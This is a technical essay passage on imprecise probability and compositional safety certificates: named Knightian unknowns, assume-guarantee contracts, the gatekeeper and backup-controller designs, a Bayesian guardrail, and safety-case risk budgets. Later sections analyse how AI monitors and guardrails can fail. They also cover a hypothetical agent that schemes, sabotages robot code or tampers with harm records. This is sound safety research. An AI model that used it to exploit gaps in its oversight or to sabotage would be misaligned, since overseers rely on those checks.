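Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming every Knightian draw. Draws with the same name always have the same result, while draws with different names can differ. In step 3 of the derivation, the draws in both branches would be named a₁. Calling the variable y on tails doesn't change the draw's name, so the derivation can't reach a program that uses a second name, a₂.

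A program with k names can then be written as a table with 2^k rows, one for each way of setting the names to true or false. Each row contains the resulting ordinary probability distribution. The credal set consists of these distributions and all their mixtures. In the pump example, one name shared by both branches gives two rows, each with a harm probability of ½. A separate name in each branch gives four rows, with harm probabilities of 0, ½, ½ and 1.

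Using names also addresses the label-swapping argument, because a designer can swap "true" and "false" for a name only by doing so everywhere the name occurs. Similarly, in the painted coin puzzle, p and "not p" had the same interval but were not interchangeable.

The monitor example shows this effect with two modules. The first module shows an amber or blue light with equal probability. The second causes harm with probability 2% under one colour and never under the other, but nobody knows which colour is dangerous. In the table below, the unknown can take a different value after each light.

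| Dangerous colour, if amber appears | Dangerous colour, if blue appears | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | Amber | 1% |
| Blue | Blue | 1% |
| Amber | Blue | 2% |
| Blue | Amber | 0% |

With one name for the dangerous colour, only the first two rows are possible, so the risk is exactly 1%. The convex powerset allows all four rows and gives a risk between 0% and 2%.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that names never make the result worse in this respect. Let f be the first module and g the second, let g ∘ f mean "run f, then g", and let R convert a module with names into credal sets without them. Their Theorem 5.6 states that

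R(g ∘ f) ⊆ R(g) ∘ R(f).

On the left, the designer combines the modules and then discards the names. On the right, the designer discards the names first and then combines the credal sets by the convex powerset rule. The left-hand set is never larger, so its risk bound is at least as tight. The table shows why. If f has m possible outputs and the unknowns in g have n possible settings, the left side allows n settings for g, while the right side allows n^m combinations because the setting can differ for each output of f.

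The tighter bound is sound only if the unknown is shared. If an intruder might act after seeing the light, the designer can give the unknown different names under amber and blue, which restores the 2% bound.

### Whether the names are necessary

Names are needed to distinguish programs that have the same probability interval but behave differently when combined with others. A program that returns a Knightian draw x and one that returns "not x" both have an interval of 0 to 1. However, a fair toss between x and x is true with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, while a fair toss between x and "not x" is true with a probability of exactly ½. A language that treated the two programs as equal would have to give the same answer for both tosses.

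Theorem 6.2 rules out every simplification of this kind. Let F be a translation from the named language into another one. Suppose F preserves the ways of combining programs, the other language meets both requirements, and the correct credal sets can still be recovered from it. Then, for any two programs f and g,

F(f) = F(g) implies f = g.

To prove this, Liell-Cock and Staton build a larger program that flips a coin. On heads it runs f, and on tails it outputs the values of all the Knightian draws. Its credal set has a separate extreme point for each row of f's table, and the tails output identifies the row, so the credal set determines the whole table. If F made f and g equal, it would also make their larger programs equal, so their tables would have to match.

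A simpler theory has to give up one of the requirements. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, give up hoisting. Every Knightian draw in their language is new, and a program can reuse a result only by storing it and passing it on. Moving a Knightian draw from in front of the branches into each branch therefore replaces one unknown with two. In return, they get a complete set of rules for diagrams of such programs, so the rules can prove that any two diagrams with the same meaning are equal.

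### What the names cost

In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) turned the theory into a working language called Imp, which Liell-Cock (2026) released in August as the package *imp-ppl*. One drawback is the number of rows, which is about a million for twenty names and about a trillion for forty. Liell-Cock and Staton note that, in general, no method can avoid exponential growth if the bounds must be tight.

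Imp also has two faster methods. One carries intervals through the calculation in a single pass. Its bounds are sound, but it doesn't track that the same unknown appears in different places. For the pumps it gives 0 to 1 even with a shared name, so sharing the name no longer narrows the bounds. The other method searches for the worst case by following gradients. It can stop at a value that isn't the worst case, so a verifier couldn't rely on it for a sound bound.

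Another problem is that teams can make mistakes when naming unknowns. If two teams give a shared unknown different names, the table still includes the rows in which both names have the same value, so the bound is sound but may be loose. Giving two separate unknowns the same name is more serious because it can make the bound too low. Suppose one team models the plant under amber, another models it under blue, and both use the name "fault" for unrelated faults. If amber is dangerous when "fault" is true and blue is dangerous when it is false, Imp reports a risk of exactly 1%, although the correct bound is 2%.

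Imp rejects programs that use the same name in two consecutive steps. It has to allow the same name in two branches, because a designer reuses a name there to mark an unknown that the branches share. A designer should therefore use a new name by default, and reuse one only with evidence that the unknown is the same.

New names don't represent ignorance about whether failures are dependent, though. LocalCharts' *Compositional imprecise probability* describes several ways to combine two credal sets. One allows only independent combinations of their members, while another allows every joint distribution whose marginals belong to those sets. Imp's ordinary coin flips are independent of each other. If two safeguards each fail with probability at most 0.001 and the designer gives their failure rates separate names, Imp bounds the chance of both failing at 0.000001, whereas the Fréchet bound is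 0.001. To get the larger bound, the designer must add another Knightian draw that determines whether the safeguards fail together.

A constant but unknown rate is harder to represent. The delivery drone's dented blade, for example, makes it drift with the same unknown probability λ at every step. The probability that it drifts on exactly one of two steps is 2λ(1 − λ), which is between 0 and ½. If both steps use one Knightian draw, the drone drifts on both or neither, so this probability is 0. Two separate draws allow any probability from 0 to 1. The theory's credal sets have finitely many extreme points, but here every value of λ gives a different extreme point. The designer could make a Knightian choice among, say, eleven rates from 0% to 100%, but the resulting bounds may be slightly too narrow.

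Liell-Cock and Staton's language is also limited to finitely many outcomes and has no loops, and they leave both extensions for later work. In its call for proposals, by contrast, ARIA wanted world models that could include differential equations.

### Adding evidence

Staton gave a short talk on this approach at an ARIA workshop in Birmingham in March 2024. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists commutative monads for imprecise probability as the first discussion topic. Participants discussed whether the approach could be combined with updating on evidence, and suggested adding named unknowns to an existing method that works with unnormalised probabilities. They left open how to implement names, which programs to treat as equal, and whether any of this would help in practice.

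Evidence can now be handled in finite programs. Sarkis and Zanasi added a step that discards runs contradicting the evidence, and Imp has a similar one. Imp applies the generalized Bayes rule to each row of the table. It gives weight zero to every run that contradicts the evidence, then rescales the row's remaining weights so that they add up to 1. Rows in which the evidence is impossible are dropped.

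Liell-Cock and Staton illustrate this with a family that has one human child and one adopted alien child. The human child is a boy with probability ½, and the probability that the alien is a boy is unknown. Given that at least one child is a boy, the probability that both are boys is ½ if the alien is a boy and 0 if it isn't, so the interval is 0 to ½.

The original rule that designers can delete any unused step no longer holds, because deleting an "observe" step changes the answer even though the program never uses its result. Names also don't prevent dilation. After the pump program with one shared name observes the route, the probability of harm is 1 in one row of the table and 0 in the other. But the table records which row gives which result for each route, so a later calculation can recover the original ½.

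Conditioning also makes it harder to find the worst case one module at a time. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) gives an example that begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, harm occurs with probability 75% and the evidence always appears. On tails, a Knightian choice selects one of two options. Each option makes the evidence appear with some probability and, independently, causes harm with that same probability.

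| Option on tails | Chance of the evidence on tails | Risk on tails, given the evidence | Risk for the whole program, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Second | 5% | 5% | 71.7% |

The second option is safer on tails but makes the whole program riskier. It makes the evidence so rare on tails that anyone who sees it can be fairly sure the toss was heads, where the risk is 75%. If the risk on heads were 55%, the first option would be riskier. An engineer who knew only that the risk on tails was between 5% and 50% couldn't work out either total. Imp avoids the problem by rescaling the weights only at the end of the program.

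Gürtler and Kaminski's own language, noDice, suits unknowns that react to events. Its Knightian choices have no names, and each can depend on everything that has happened so far. Gürtler and Kaminski use it to model a plane that is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle can choose a new speed at each step, and an imperfect sensor reports its position. Given three readings that suggest the vehicle has crossed, noDice bounds the probability that it is still on the runway at about 3.6%. Imp would need a separate name for the vehicle's choice in every situation it could face. A choice that can depend on the colours of ten two-coloured lights, for example, would need 1,024 names, one for each possible history.

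It is still unclear whether named unknowns help in practice. Imp's published examples are urns, probability puzzles and a robot with three possible positions, and its largest timing test has 13 Knightian draws. Neither Imp nor noDice can handle loops or continuous quantities.

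## Guarantees passed across interfaces between components

Imp and noDice treat a combined system as one program, so someone needs a complete model of it. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in the 1980s, works with separate models. Each team proves that its module behaves well if its inputs meet some condition. The teams then check that each condition follows from what the other modules guarantee.

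An assumption and a guarantee together form a contract. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) describes how engineers compose contracts for parts into a contract for a system and order contracts by refinement. A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A supplier can therefore replace a module with one whose contract refines the original, without anyone rechecking the rest of the system. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) had already extended the idea to unreliable components, though with few direct applications.

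When guarantees are certain, they can be chained, so if A ensures B and B ensures C, then A ensures C. This doesn't always work for guarantees that hold only with some probability.

### Why conditional bounds do not chain

In his first programme thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple gives a general form for the statements that a proof certificate should establish about a subsystem. For every value of a parameter θ,

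l(θ) ≤ P(B holds at time t₁ | A holds at time t₀) ≤ u(θ).

A and B are conditions on the subsystem's state. The parameter (the outdoor temperature, for example) can affect A, B, the two times, and the limits l and u.

Suppose two teams use this form for a cooling system. Let A be "the coolant is contaminated", B "the pump is running" and C "the plant stays cool". The coolant is contaminated in 1% of runs, the pump always runs, and the plant overheats exactly when the coolant is contaminated. The pump team certifies that P(B | A) = 1, and the cooling team certifies that P(C | B) = 0.99. Both certificates are correct, but their product is 0.99, while P(C | A) is 0 because the plant overheats in every contaminated run.

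The correct product is

P(B and C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The cooling team supplied P(C | B), an average over all runs with the pump on, and the coolant was clean in 99% of those runs. As with the monitor's rare amber light, an average risk of 1% does not limit the risk in a particular 1% of runs.

Credal sets don't cause this failure, since the example has a single, fully known distribution. Certifying P(C | B) for every distribution in a credal set wouldn't prevent it either.

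### A promise for every state

The chain works if the cooling team's promise holds for every state that satisfies B. Suppose the pump team promises that, given A, condition B fails with probability at most ε. The cooling team promises that C fails with probability at most δ from each state s that satisfies B. The state must include everything that affects what happens next, so that A adds no information once s is known. Then, summing over the states that satisfy B,

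P(C | A) ≥ Σ P(s | A) × P(C | s) ≥ (1 − δ) × Σ P(s | A) ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − ε).

The probability of failure is therefore at most ε + δ − εδ. The teams don't have to assume that their modules fail independently, because δ applies whatever the pump has done. With credal sets, the same derivation applies to each distribution, so the chained bound is sound if both guarantees hold for every distribution in the set. The bound can be loose if the modules share an unknown, because ε and δ may then come from different values of that unknown.

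A guarantee that holds for every state satisfying B also holds for every input distribution that satisfies B with certainty, because the failure rate under such a distribution is an average of the rates for single states. To express this guarantee in Dalrymple's form, the team lets θ range over the states that satisfy B and uses "the state is θ" as the precondition. If the state is continuous, each exact value usually has probability zero, so the team can't condition on it in the ordinary way. The certificate then has to describe how the module behaves when started from that state.

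The stronger guarantee can raise the module's own bound by a factor of up to 1/q, where q is the rarest state's share of the cases. In the cooling example, the team's bound rises from 1% to 100%. If all the failures were spread evenly over a tenth of the cases, it would rise to 10%.

The teams can recover some of this by changing the condition at the interface. If B becomes "the pump is running and the coolant is clean", the cooling team's bound falls to zero. The pump team must then promise clean coolant, which it can't do for a run that starts contaminated, so the chain correctly yields no guarantee for such runs.

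The condition can also be a probability. Suppose the plant overheats in 0.1% of clean runs as well as in every contaminated one. For every input distribution with at most 1% contamination, the cooling team can promise a failure rate of at most

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%.

The supplier of the coolant must then promise that at most 1% of runs are contaminated.

### Chaining promises about probabilities

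In 2010, Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman, David Parker and Hongyang Qu published rules for guarantees passed between components. The rules apply to probabilistic automata, in which a controller picks an action at each step and the next state follows a known probability distribution. The components run in parallel and take certain actions together.

Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate the rules with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

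| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | None | Collision with probability below 0.1 |
| Channel | Collision with probability below 0.1 | Broadcast with probability at least 0.8 |
| Receiver | Broadcast with probability at least 0.8 | Message received with probability at least 0.7 |

The message therefore arrives with probability at least 0.7. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 would be a mistake, because the receiver's figure already accounts for messages the channel loses. A receiver that picks up 87.5% of broadcasts would meet the contract exactly, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

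The rules are sound because any controller of the whole system acts on each module like a randomised controller of that module alone, giving the module's events the same probabilities as in the whole system. A team must therefore check its guarantee against every controller its module could face, including controllers that stop partway. When two modules take a step together, the combined automaton multiplies their probabilities, treating their random outcomes as independent. Any common cause of failure must therefore appear somewhere in the model, and the rules don't cover random steps whose dependence is unknown.

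A single guarantee may not be enough for a module with several exits. Suppose a robot can leave a room through the left door with probability 90% or, by acting differently, through the right door with probability 80%. Which is better depends on what lies behind the doors. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) therefore describes each module by a Pareto curve, which records the best trade-offs its controller can achieve. An earlier paper on the same kind of diagram, *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023), computes the best expected reward for a whole Markov decision process from its parts and reports that this is faster. Both methods assume known transition probabilities, so neither allows credal sets.

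### Which credal sets the rules allow

Mertens and colleagues extend Kwiatkowska's rules to unknown probabilities. Their conference paper, *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025), covers unknown parameters that have one value throughout the system. The 2026 version adds automata in which each action leads to a credal set of distributions over next states, and an adversary called nature picks one of them. Whether the chaining rule remains sound for the combined model depends on the details:

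| What is unknown | Chaining rule |
|---|---|
| Parameters with one value throughout the system | Sound |
| Convex credal sets, with nature choosing afresh at each step | Sound |
| Convex credal sets, with nature repeating its choice whenever a state and action recur | Unsound |
| Credal sets that aren't convex | Unsound |
| Convex credal sets, with the combined model storing only an interval for each joint outcome | Unsound |

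When components share parameters, the rule is sound but can be conservative. In one example, it proves a guarantee for parameter values up to 10%, while an analysis of the whole system shows that the guarantee holds up to about 11.1%.

In the counterexample for repeated choices, a module makes the same random move twice. The move succeeds with an unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, and the unwanted sequence is a success followed by a failure. If q is the same both times, the sequence has probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. In the combined model, the other module has changed state between the two moves, so they count as different situations and q can differ between them. If q is 0.9 for the first move and 0.1 for the second, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

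If q is fixed, 25% is the right bound and the combined model is too loose. A designer should then declare q as a parameter, since the rule is sound for parameters. If q can change between the moves, the team should have checked its guarantee against a changing q.

To see why convexity matters, suppose a module's probability of success is either 0.1 or 0.9. The promise "if success has probability at least 0.4, it has probability at least 0.8" is true for both values. But if another module tosses a fair coin, the probability of success can be 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. The overall probability is then 0.5, and the promise is false. A convex set containing 0.1 and 0.9 also contains 0.5, so with a convex set the team would have found the problem when checking its own module.

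As in the urn of marbles, storing only an interval for each probability can lose the limit on their sum. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, a module enters a certain state with probability at most 90%. The combined model splits this state in two, according to the state of the other module, and limits the two parts to 45% and 90%. Probabilities of 5% and 90% satisfy both limits but add up to 95%. A verification tool that simplifies the combined model this way can therefore report a higher risk than the module's own team has proved.

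### Learned controllers with certificates

One way to obtain a guarantee for every permitted starting state of a continuous system is a reach-avoid supermartingale, one of the certificates listed in Dalrymple's thesis. This is a function V that assigns each state a non-negative number, at most 1 at every permitted starting state and at least λ in the unsafe region. The average value of V falls at each step until the system reaches its target or the unsafe region. If the system reaches the unsafe region with probability h, this contributes at least hλ to the average of V. The average started at no more than 1, so h is at most 1/λ.

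Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, tighten this bound by accounting for the time a system with limited step size needs to reach the unsafe region. In an illustration with λ = 100, the guaranteed probability of success rises from 99% to about 99.87%. They then train a neural network and a certificate for each leg of a task. Each certificate covers every state in the region where the previous leg ends, so the legs' guaranteed probabilities can be multiplied together.

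Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on an agent that crosses a grid of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbs its movement. An earlier method that treated the journey as a single task produced no guarantee. When the journey was split into three legs, the legs had guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and they report 33.0% for the whole journey. They also report guarantees for each leg of a five-leg route, which multiply to only about 20%. To guarantee 99% over three legs with equal guarantees, each leg would need about 99.7%.

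The true success rate is probably much higher than 33%, since none of the plotted sample paths touched a wall. But a safety case can use only the proven lower bound, which allows up to a 67% chance of failure in a small simulated world.

The noise in this experiment has one known distribution, so the method doesn't currently allow credal sets. A designer could add them by requiring the average of V to decrease under every distribution in the set. The bound of 1/λ would then hold even if the distribution changed within the set at each step, as a rectangular set allows. Finding a suitable V would be harder, because the same function must work for all the distributions.

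### Promises that depend on each other

When two modules form a feedback loop, each one's guarantee may depend on the other's. Suppose two checkers screen requests, and each copies the other's verdict. Each team can truthfully guarantee that its checker passes at most 1% of harmful requests, provided that the other checker does too. Both guarantees remain true even if the checkers pass every harmful request, because then neither assumption holds, so together they don't show whether the system meets the 1% limit.

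One remedy is to find a promise that needs no assumption. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors have a rule for loops that does this, and Mertens and colleagues prove it for convex credal sets when nature chooses afresh at each step. For a controller and a tank, the rule might use these three promises:

1. If sensor readings arrive on time with probability at least 99%, the controller's commands are all safe with probability at least 98%.
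2. If the commands are all safe with probability at least 98%, the tank stays below its limit with probability at least 97%.
3. The tank's sensor readings arrive on time with probability at least 99%, whatever the commands.

The third promise starts the chain, and without it the first two would prove nothing. The conclusion is that the tank stays below its limit with probability at least 97%.

*Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes two agents that each assume the other will meet its specification with a certain probability. The formula for each agent's guarantee involves only that agent's own model and policy, so the guarantee holds by construction and the other agent can rely on it without circular reasoning.

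If no promise is free of assumptions, a delay can break the circle. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, study modules whose output depends only on their current state. The current input affects only the next state. Each team proves two statements about its module:

- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
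- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

The designer also checks the connections between the modules by showing that the modules' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply each module's assumption. If all the modules start in safe states, their outputs meet the guarantees, so their inputs meet the assumptions and their next states are safe. The same argument applies at every later step. Suppose each of the checkers copies the other's previous verdict, and both start with "reject". Induction proves that they reject every request. If both started with "pass", the base case would fail.

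When safety is only probable, induction gives a guarantee that weakens as the run gets longer, as it does with model errors. If each checker misreads the other's verdict with probability at most one in ten thousand at each step, whatever has happened before, the guaranteed chance of 1,000 steps without a mistake is about 82%. After a mistake, an assumption is false and the promises no longer apply. In this system, a single wrong "pass" would travel back and forth between the checkers until another misreading removed it. A guarantee for long runs therefore requires modules that recover from errors.

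### Feedback in continuous systems

Capucci and Myers also treat systems that recover, using Lyapunov functions. Such a function φ measures how far a module is from its resting state, much as energy does for a pendulum. The team proves that φ falls on its own and that the inputs can raise it only at a limited rate. Suppose two modules disturb each other, and their certificates state that

rate of change of φ₁ ≤ −φ₁ + cφ₂

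rate of change of φ₂ ≤ −φ₂ + cφ₁.

Adding these gives

rate of change of (φ₁ + φ₂) ≤ −(1 − c)(φ₁ + φ₂).

If c is 0.5, the total disturbance dies away, though half as fast as without the feedback. If c is 1.2, both certificates are correct but still allow the disturbance to grow without limit. Capucci and Myers call the margin that the wiring uses up "slack". Slacks add up as a designer connects more modules, and the combined system is certified as stable only if some margin remains.

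These certificates concern stability and contain no probabilities. The general framework is broader, because a module's update can return a single next state, a set of possible next states or a distribution over them. It can probably handle credal sets too, since a designer can supply other kinds of update and a rule for pairing the updates of two modules. Capucci and Myers don't work out that case, and they leave detailed treatment of partially observed Markov decision processes and an extension to supermartingale certificates for later work. ARIA funded both authors. Their paper develops the algebra and doesn't yet include a tool that checks models.

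## What safety architectures can certify by composition

At the first workshop of ARIA's programme, in December 2023, participants asked how to build a safety proof for a whole system from safety proofs of its components. Dalrymple lists the question in an appendix to his thesis. Dilation and the loose bounds that come from combining modules suggest a sceptical answer:

1. A deployed system must act on evidence that arrives while it runs.
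2. Conditioning on that evidence can raise the risk bound whatever the evidence turns out to be.
3. Designers have to join modules without fully knowing how their failures are related.
4. The bound for the whole system will therefore be vacuous or rest on assumptions that nobody has proved.

### How far the sceptical argument holds

Deployed systems must act on evidence, but they can do so without recalculating their risk bounds. A thermostat responds to the temperature by following a fixed rule, and a verifier can bound the risk of that rule before anyone switches the thermostat on. The same is true of a neural network with fixed weights, and of a system that learns, if the world model covers how it learns. However, an advance bound is sound only if the credal set contains the true distribution, so data that no member of the set could plausibly have produced would be evidence against the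 world model and would undermine the whole certificate. Dalrymple wants run-time monitoring to look for such anomalies, especially in the quantities that the safety proof relies on.

An advance bound remains sound despite dilation. If a policy's risk is at most 0.0001 under every distribution in the credal set, the light doesn't change that. But the certificate gives no guarantee for amber runs in particular, and a worker beside the plant may want one.

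A designer can keep the risk within 0.0001 after any reading by setting a lower advance bound. A reading with probability q raises the risk by a factor of at most 1/q, so an advance bound of q × 0.0001 is enough. The designer has to halve the advance bound for a light with two equally frequent colours, and divide it by 64 for the 64 possible sequences of colours over six hours. This approach is hopeless for a detailed camera image.

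A certificate that holds from every state in a region, as a reach-avoid supermartingale does, also protects against dilation, provided the evidence carries no information about the future beyond what it reveals about the current state. No evidence can then raise the risk above the certified figure while the system stays in the region. But the figure must cover the worst state. For the monitored plant, it must cover an amber light when amber is the warning, so it would be 2% from the start.

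Designers rarely know exactly how failures are related, but this matters little for modules in series or for contracts that hold for every permitted input state. Redundant safeguards are the difficult case, because the product rule improves on the risk bound for a single safeguard only by assuming that failures are independent.

All guarantees of this kind rest on assumptions, since Dalrymple and colleagues define them relative to a world model. They note that testing relies on assumptions too. A million miles without an intervention suggests that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars. The sceptical argument is therefore too strong as a case against composition in general, but it is a good reason to distrust any very low bound that comes from redundancy, unless the system's designers can say which dependence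 assumption produced it and how they tested that assumption.

### The gatekeeper and its backup controller

In ARIA's original design, a gatekeeper is an AI-based safeguard that keeps another AI system within agreed limits. Fine-tuned frontier models help scientists write the world model and the safety specification, and people audit both. Other models train the controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification. A formally verified program checks the proof, and only a controller whose proof passes goes into service.

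Dalrymple's thesis describes the black-box simplex architecture as an alternative to proving everything before deployment. The architecture pairs the main controller with a simpler backup. Before each action, a verifier must certify that the backup would still be very likely to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The previous check already established that the backup can recover, so the safety of the whole arrangement follows by induction.

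If the backup's recovery is only very likely, every action carries some risk, and these risks add up. To keep the total within 0.0001 over 1,000 actions, the verifier must ensure that the chance of the backup being unable to recover is at most one in ten million for each action.

A verifier that sees only sensor readings has to condition its credal set on them, and a badly chosen stop rule can then halt the system every time. Suppose the main controller has a risk of exactly 0.00008 per run, within a limit of 0.0001, and the plant has the two-coloured light from the monitor example. The conditional bound is 0.00016 after either colour. A rule that hands control to the backup whenever the conditional bound exceeds 0.0001 will therefore do so on every run, although every distribution in the credal set puts the main controller within the limit. Even if the backup shuts the plant down safely,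 the certified controller is never used. If shutting down is itself dangerous, as it was for the ventilator, the stop rule could take the system over the limit.

To avoid this, the verifier can treat the main controller, the stop rule and the backup as one policy and bound its risk in advance. Ammann describes cyber-physical applications with a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour is certified for safety, robustness and performance. The performance requirement matters because a system that always stops can pass a safety test. Checking performance would show before deployment that the light triggers the backup on every run.

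An advance calculation also helps the designer decide which readings should trigger the backup. Suppose stopping is harmless. If nobody knows what amber means, stopping on amber doesn't lower the worst case, because all the harm might occur under blue. If amber came before 70 of 100 recorded harmful runs, as in an earlier example, at most about 40% of the harm occurs under blue, so stopping on amber lowers the bound from 0.00008 to about 0.00003.

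The gatekeeper's specification can depend on a shared unknown. Dalrymple's example sets a limit of 0.0001 on the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of harm whether the AI acts or does nothing. If the same hidden conditions cause the harm either way, the probability in the specification is zero. If the patient comes to harm under the AI only when doing nothing would have been safe, it is 1%, a hundred times the limit. The two separate risks don't determine this probability, so Dalrymple's formula evaluates both courses of action under the same values of the unknowns.

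### A guardrail that searches for cautious theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that bounds the risk of each action just before an AI system takes it. The designer lists theories, each a complete probability model of the data and of harm, and gives each one a prior probability. The guardrail updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It rejects an action if a cautious but still plausible theory assigns too high a probability to harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority could outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

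Their simpler result assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail selects the theory with the highest value of

posterior probability × probability of harm.

With enough data, the selected theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. The bound can fail with less data, and the result doesn't specify how much is needed. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.1% and puts the probability of harm at 50%, while a rival has a posterior probability of 99.9% and puts it at 0.1%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the rival a score of 0.000999 and the true theory 0.0005, so the guardrail selects the rival and reports a bound of 0.1%.

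The guardrail can also be far too cautious. If the true risk is 0.0001, a theory that assigns harm probability 1 outscores the true theory until its posterior probability falls below about 0.0001, and until then the bound is vacuous.

A deployed system changes its surroundings, so its data rarely come from one fixed distribution. For the general case, Bengio and colleagues keep a set of theories. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

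true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

for every action at every time. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's posterior probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ × p.

The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, and the designer has to guess how large that prior is to choose α. δ must also fit within the risk limit, here 0.0001. If δ is 0.00005 and the true theory's prior is one in a thousand, α must be below one in 20 million. A rival theory with the same prior drops out after about 25 observations if each is twice as probable under the true theory, but a rival that makes the same predictions as the true theory never drops out.

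Suppose the monitor example has two theories with equal priors, one in which all the harm occurs under amber and another in which it all occurs under blue. Under both, the overall risk is 1% and the mix of lights is the same, so a log of the lights alone can't distinguish them. The guardrail's bound dilates to 2% after either colour. A single harmful run under amber refutes the second theory, and the bound is then 2% after amber and zero after blue. Until that run, a guardrail that averaged the theories would give 1% after either colour, but only because the priors are equal.

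As long as the records are accurate, data also cannot distinguish a theory of when harm occurs from a theory of when the system records harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that both theories stay in the set if α is small enough. The guardrail could then block a first attempt to tamper with the records, if the true theory treats tampering as harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps and dies if a reward exceeds a threshold. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and the agent often died. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10% per action, since 25 actions at that limit can carry a total risk of 93%. A risk limit for a whole run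 therefore has to be divided among its actions.

This guardrail avoids the problem of combining modules, because each theory describes the whole world and gives every shared unknown one value. But such theories may be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to derive bounds from partial explanations, and combining several of those would again require dealing with dependence between them.

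### Safety cases that add up doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine how much confidence such an argument deserves. They take two methods from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for building safety cases. One multiplies together the confidence in each part of the argument, and the other adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a part is 1 minus the confidence in it.

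Barrett and colleagues consider a claim that a company could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The argument for the claim has seven parts, and they combine the confidence in each part in two ways. With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90%, multiplying them gives about 17% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts instead gives more than 100%, which leaves no confidence. For 95% confidence in the claim, each part would need about 99.3% under either method. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to achieve, and a full safety case has many more parts.

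Only the product assumes independence, although they state that both methods do. The sum of doubts is the Fréchet bound for modules in series, applied to the parts of an argument. *Assurance 2.0* accordingly calls the sum sound, "though often highly conservative", but at high confidence it is barely conservative. The exact requirements for each part are 99.29% with the sum and 99.27% with the product. If every part of an argument has to hold, adding the doubts therefore avoids the independence assumption and barely raises the requirement for each part.

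More elaborate methods require more judgments. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) lists the inputs that a method based on Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, needs at each step of an argument: a combining rule, two parameters for each sub-claim and one for the parent claim. A step with six sub-claims therefore needs 14 inputs. These inputs describe how the sub-claims affect the parent, not how likely they are to fail together. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs, and cites Duan and co-authors' conclusion that real cases may need more complex operators than the basic ones in subjective logic.

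Confidence in an argument is also different from a bound on harm. Suppose an argument supports a 0.01% bound on the probability of harm, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed. If harm could be certain when the argument is flawed, the bound on total risk rises to about 5%. If other evidence limits the risk to 1% in that case, the bound is about 0.06%, still six times the original.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial safety case with an explicit risk budget. In it, a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The main claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm, such as a death or a loss above $10 million, is below 1 in 10,000 over three months. The budget allows 1 in 20,000 for human malice,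 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims that conflict with the company's.

These limits add up to the total however the causes depend on one another. The case requires every harm scenario to belong to exactly one branch, but at least one would be enough, because counting a scenario twice only loosens the bound. A scenario that belonged to no branch would make the bound unsound. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or the company's own systems, but further down, the draft assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to the robots' code, leaving nothing for the company's systems.

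Dependence matters more for the safeguards against harmful code. Code review is meant to catch it, and physical limits on the robot are meant to prevent injury if review fails. Suppose the agent is certain to attempt sabotage, and each layer fails with probability 1 in 200. If the layers are independent, the risk is 1 in 40,000, exactly the amount budgeted, but if their dependence is unknown, the risk could be as high as 1 in 200.

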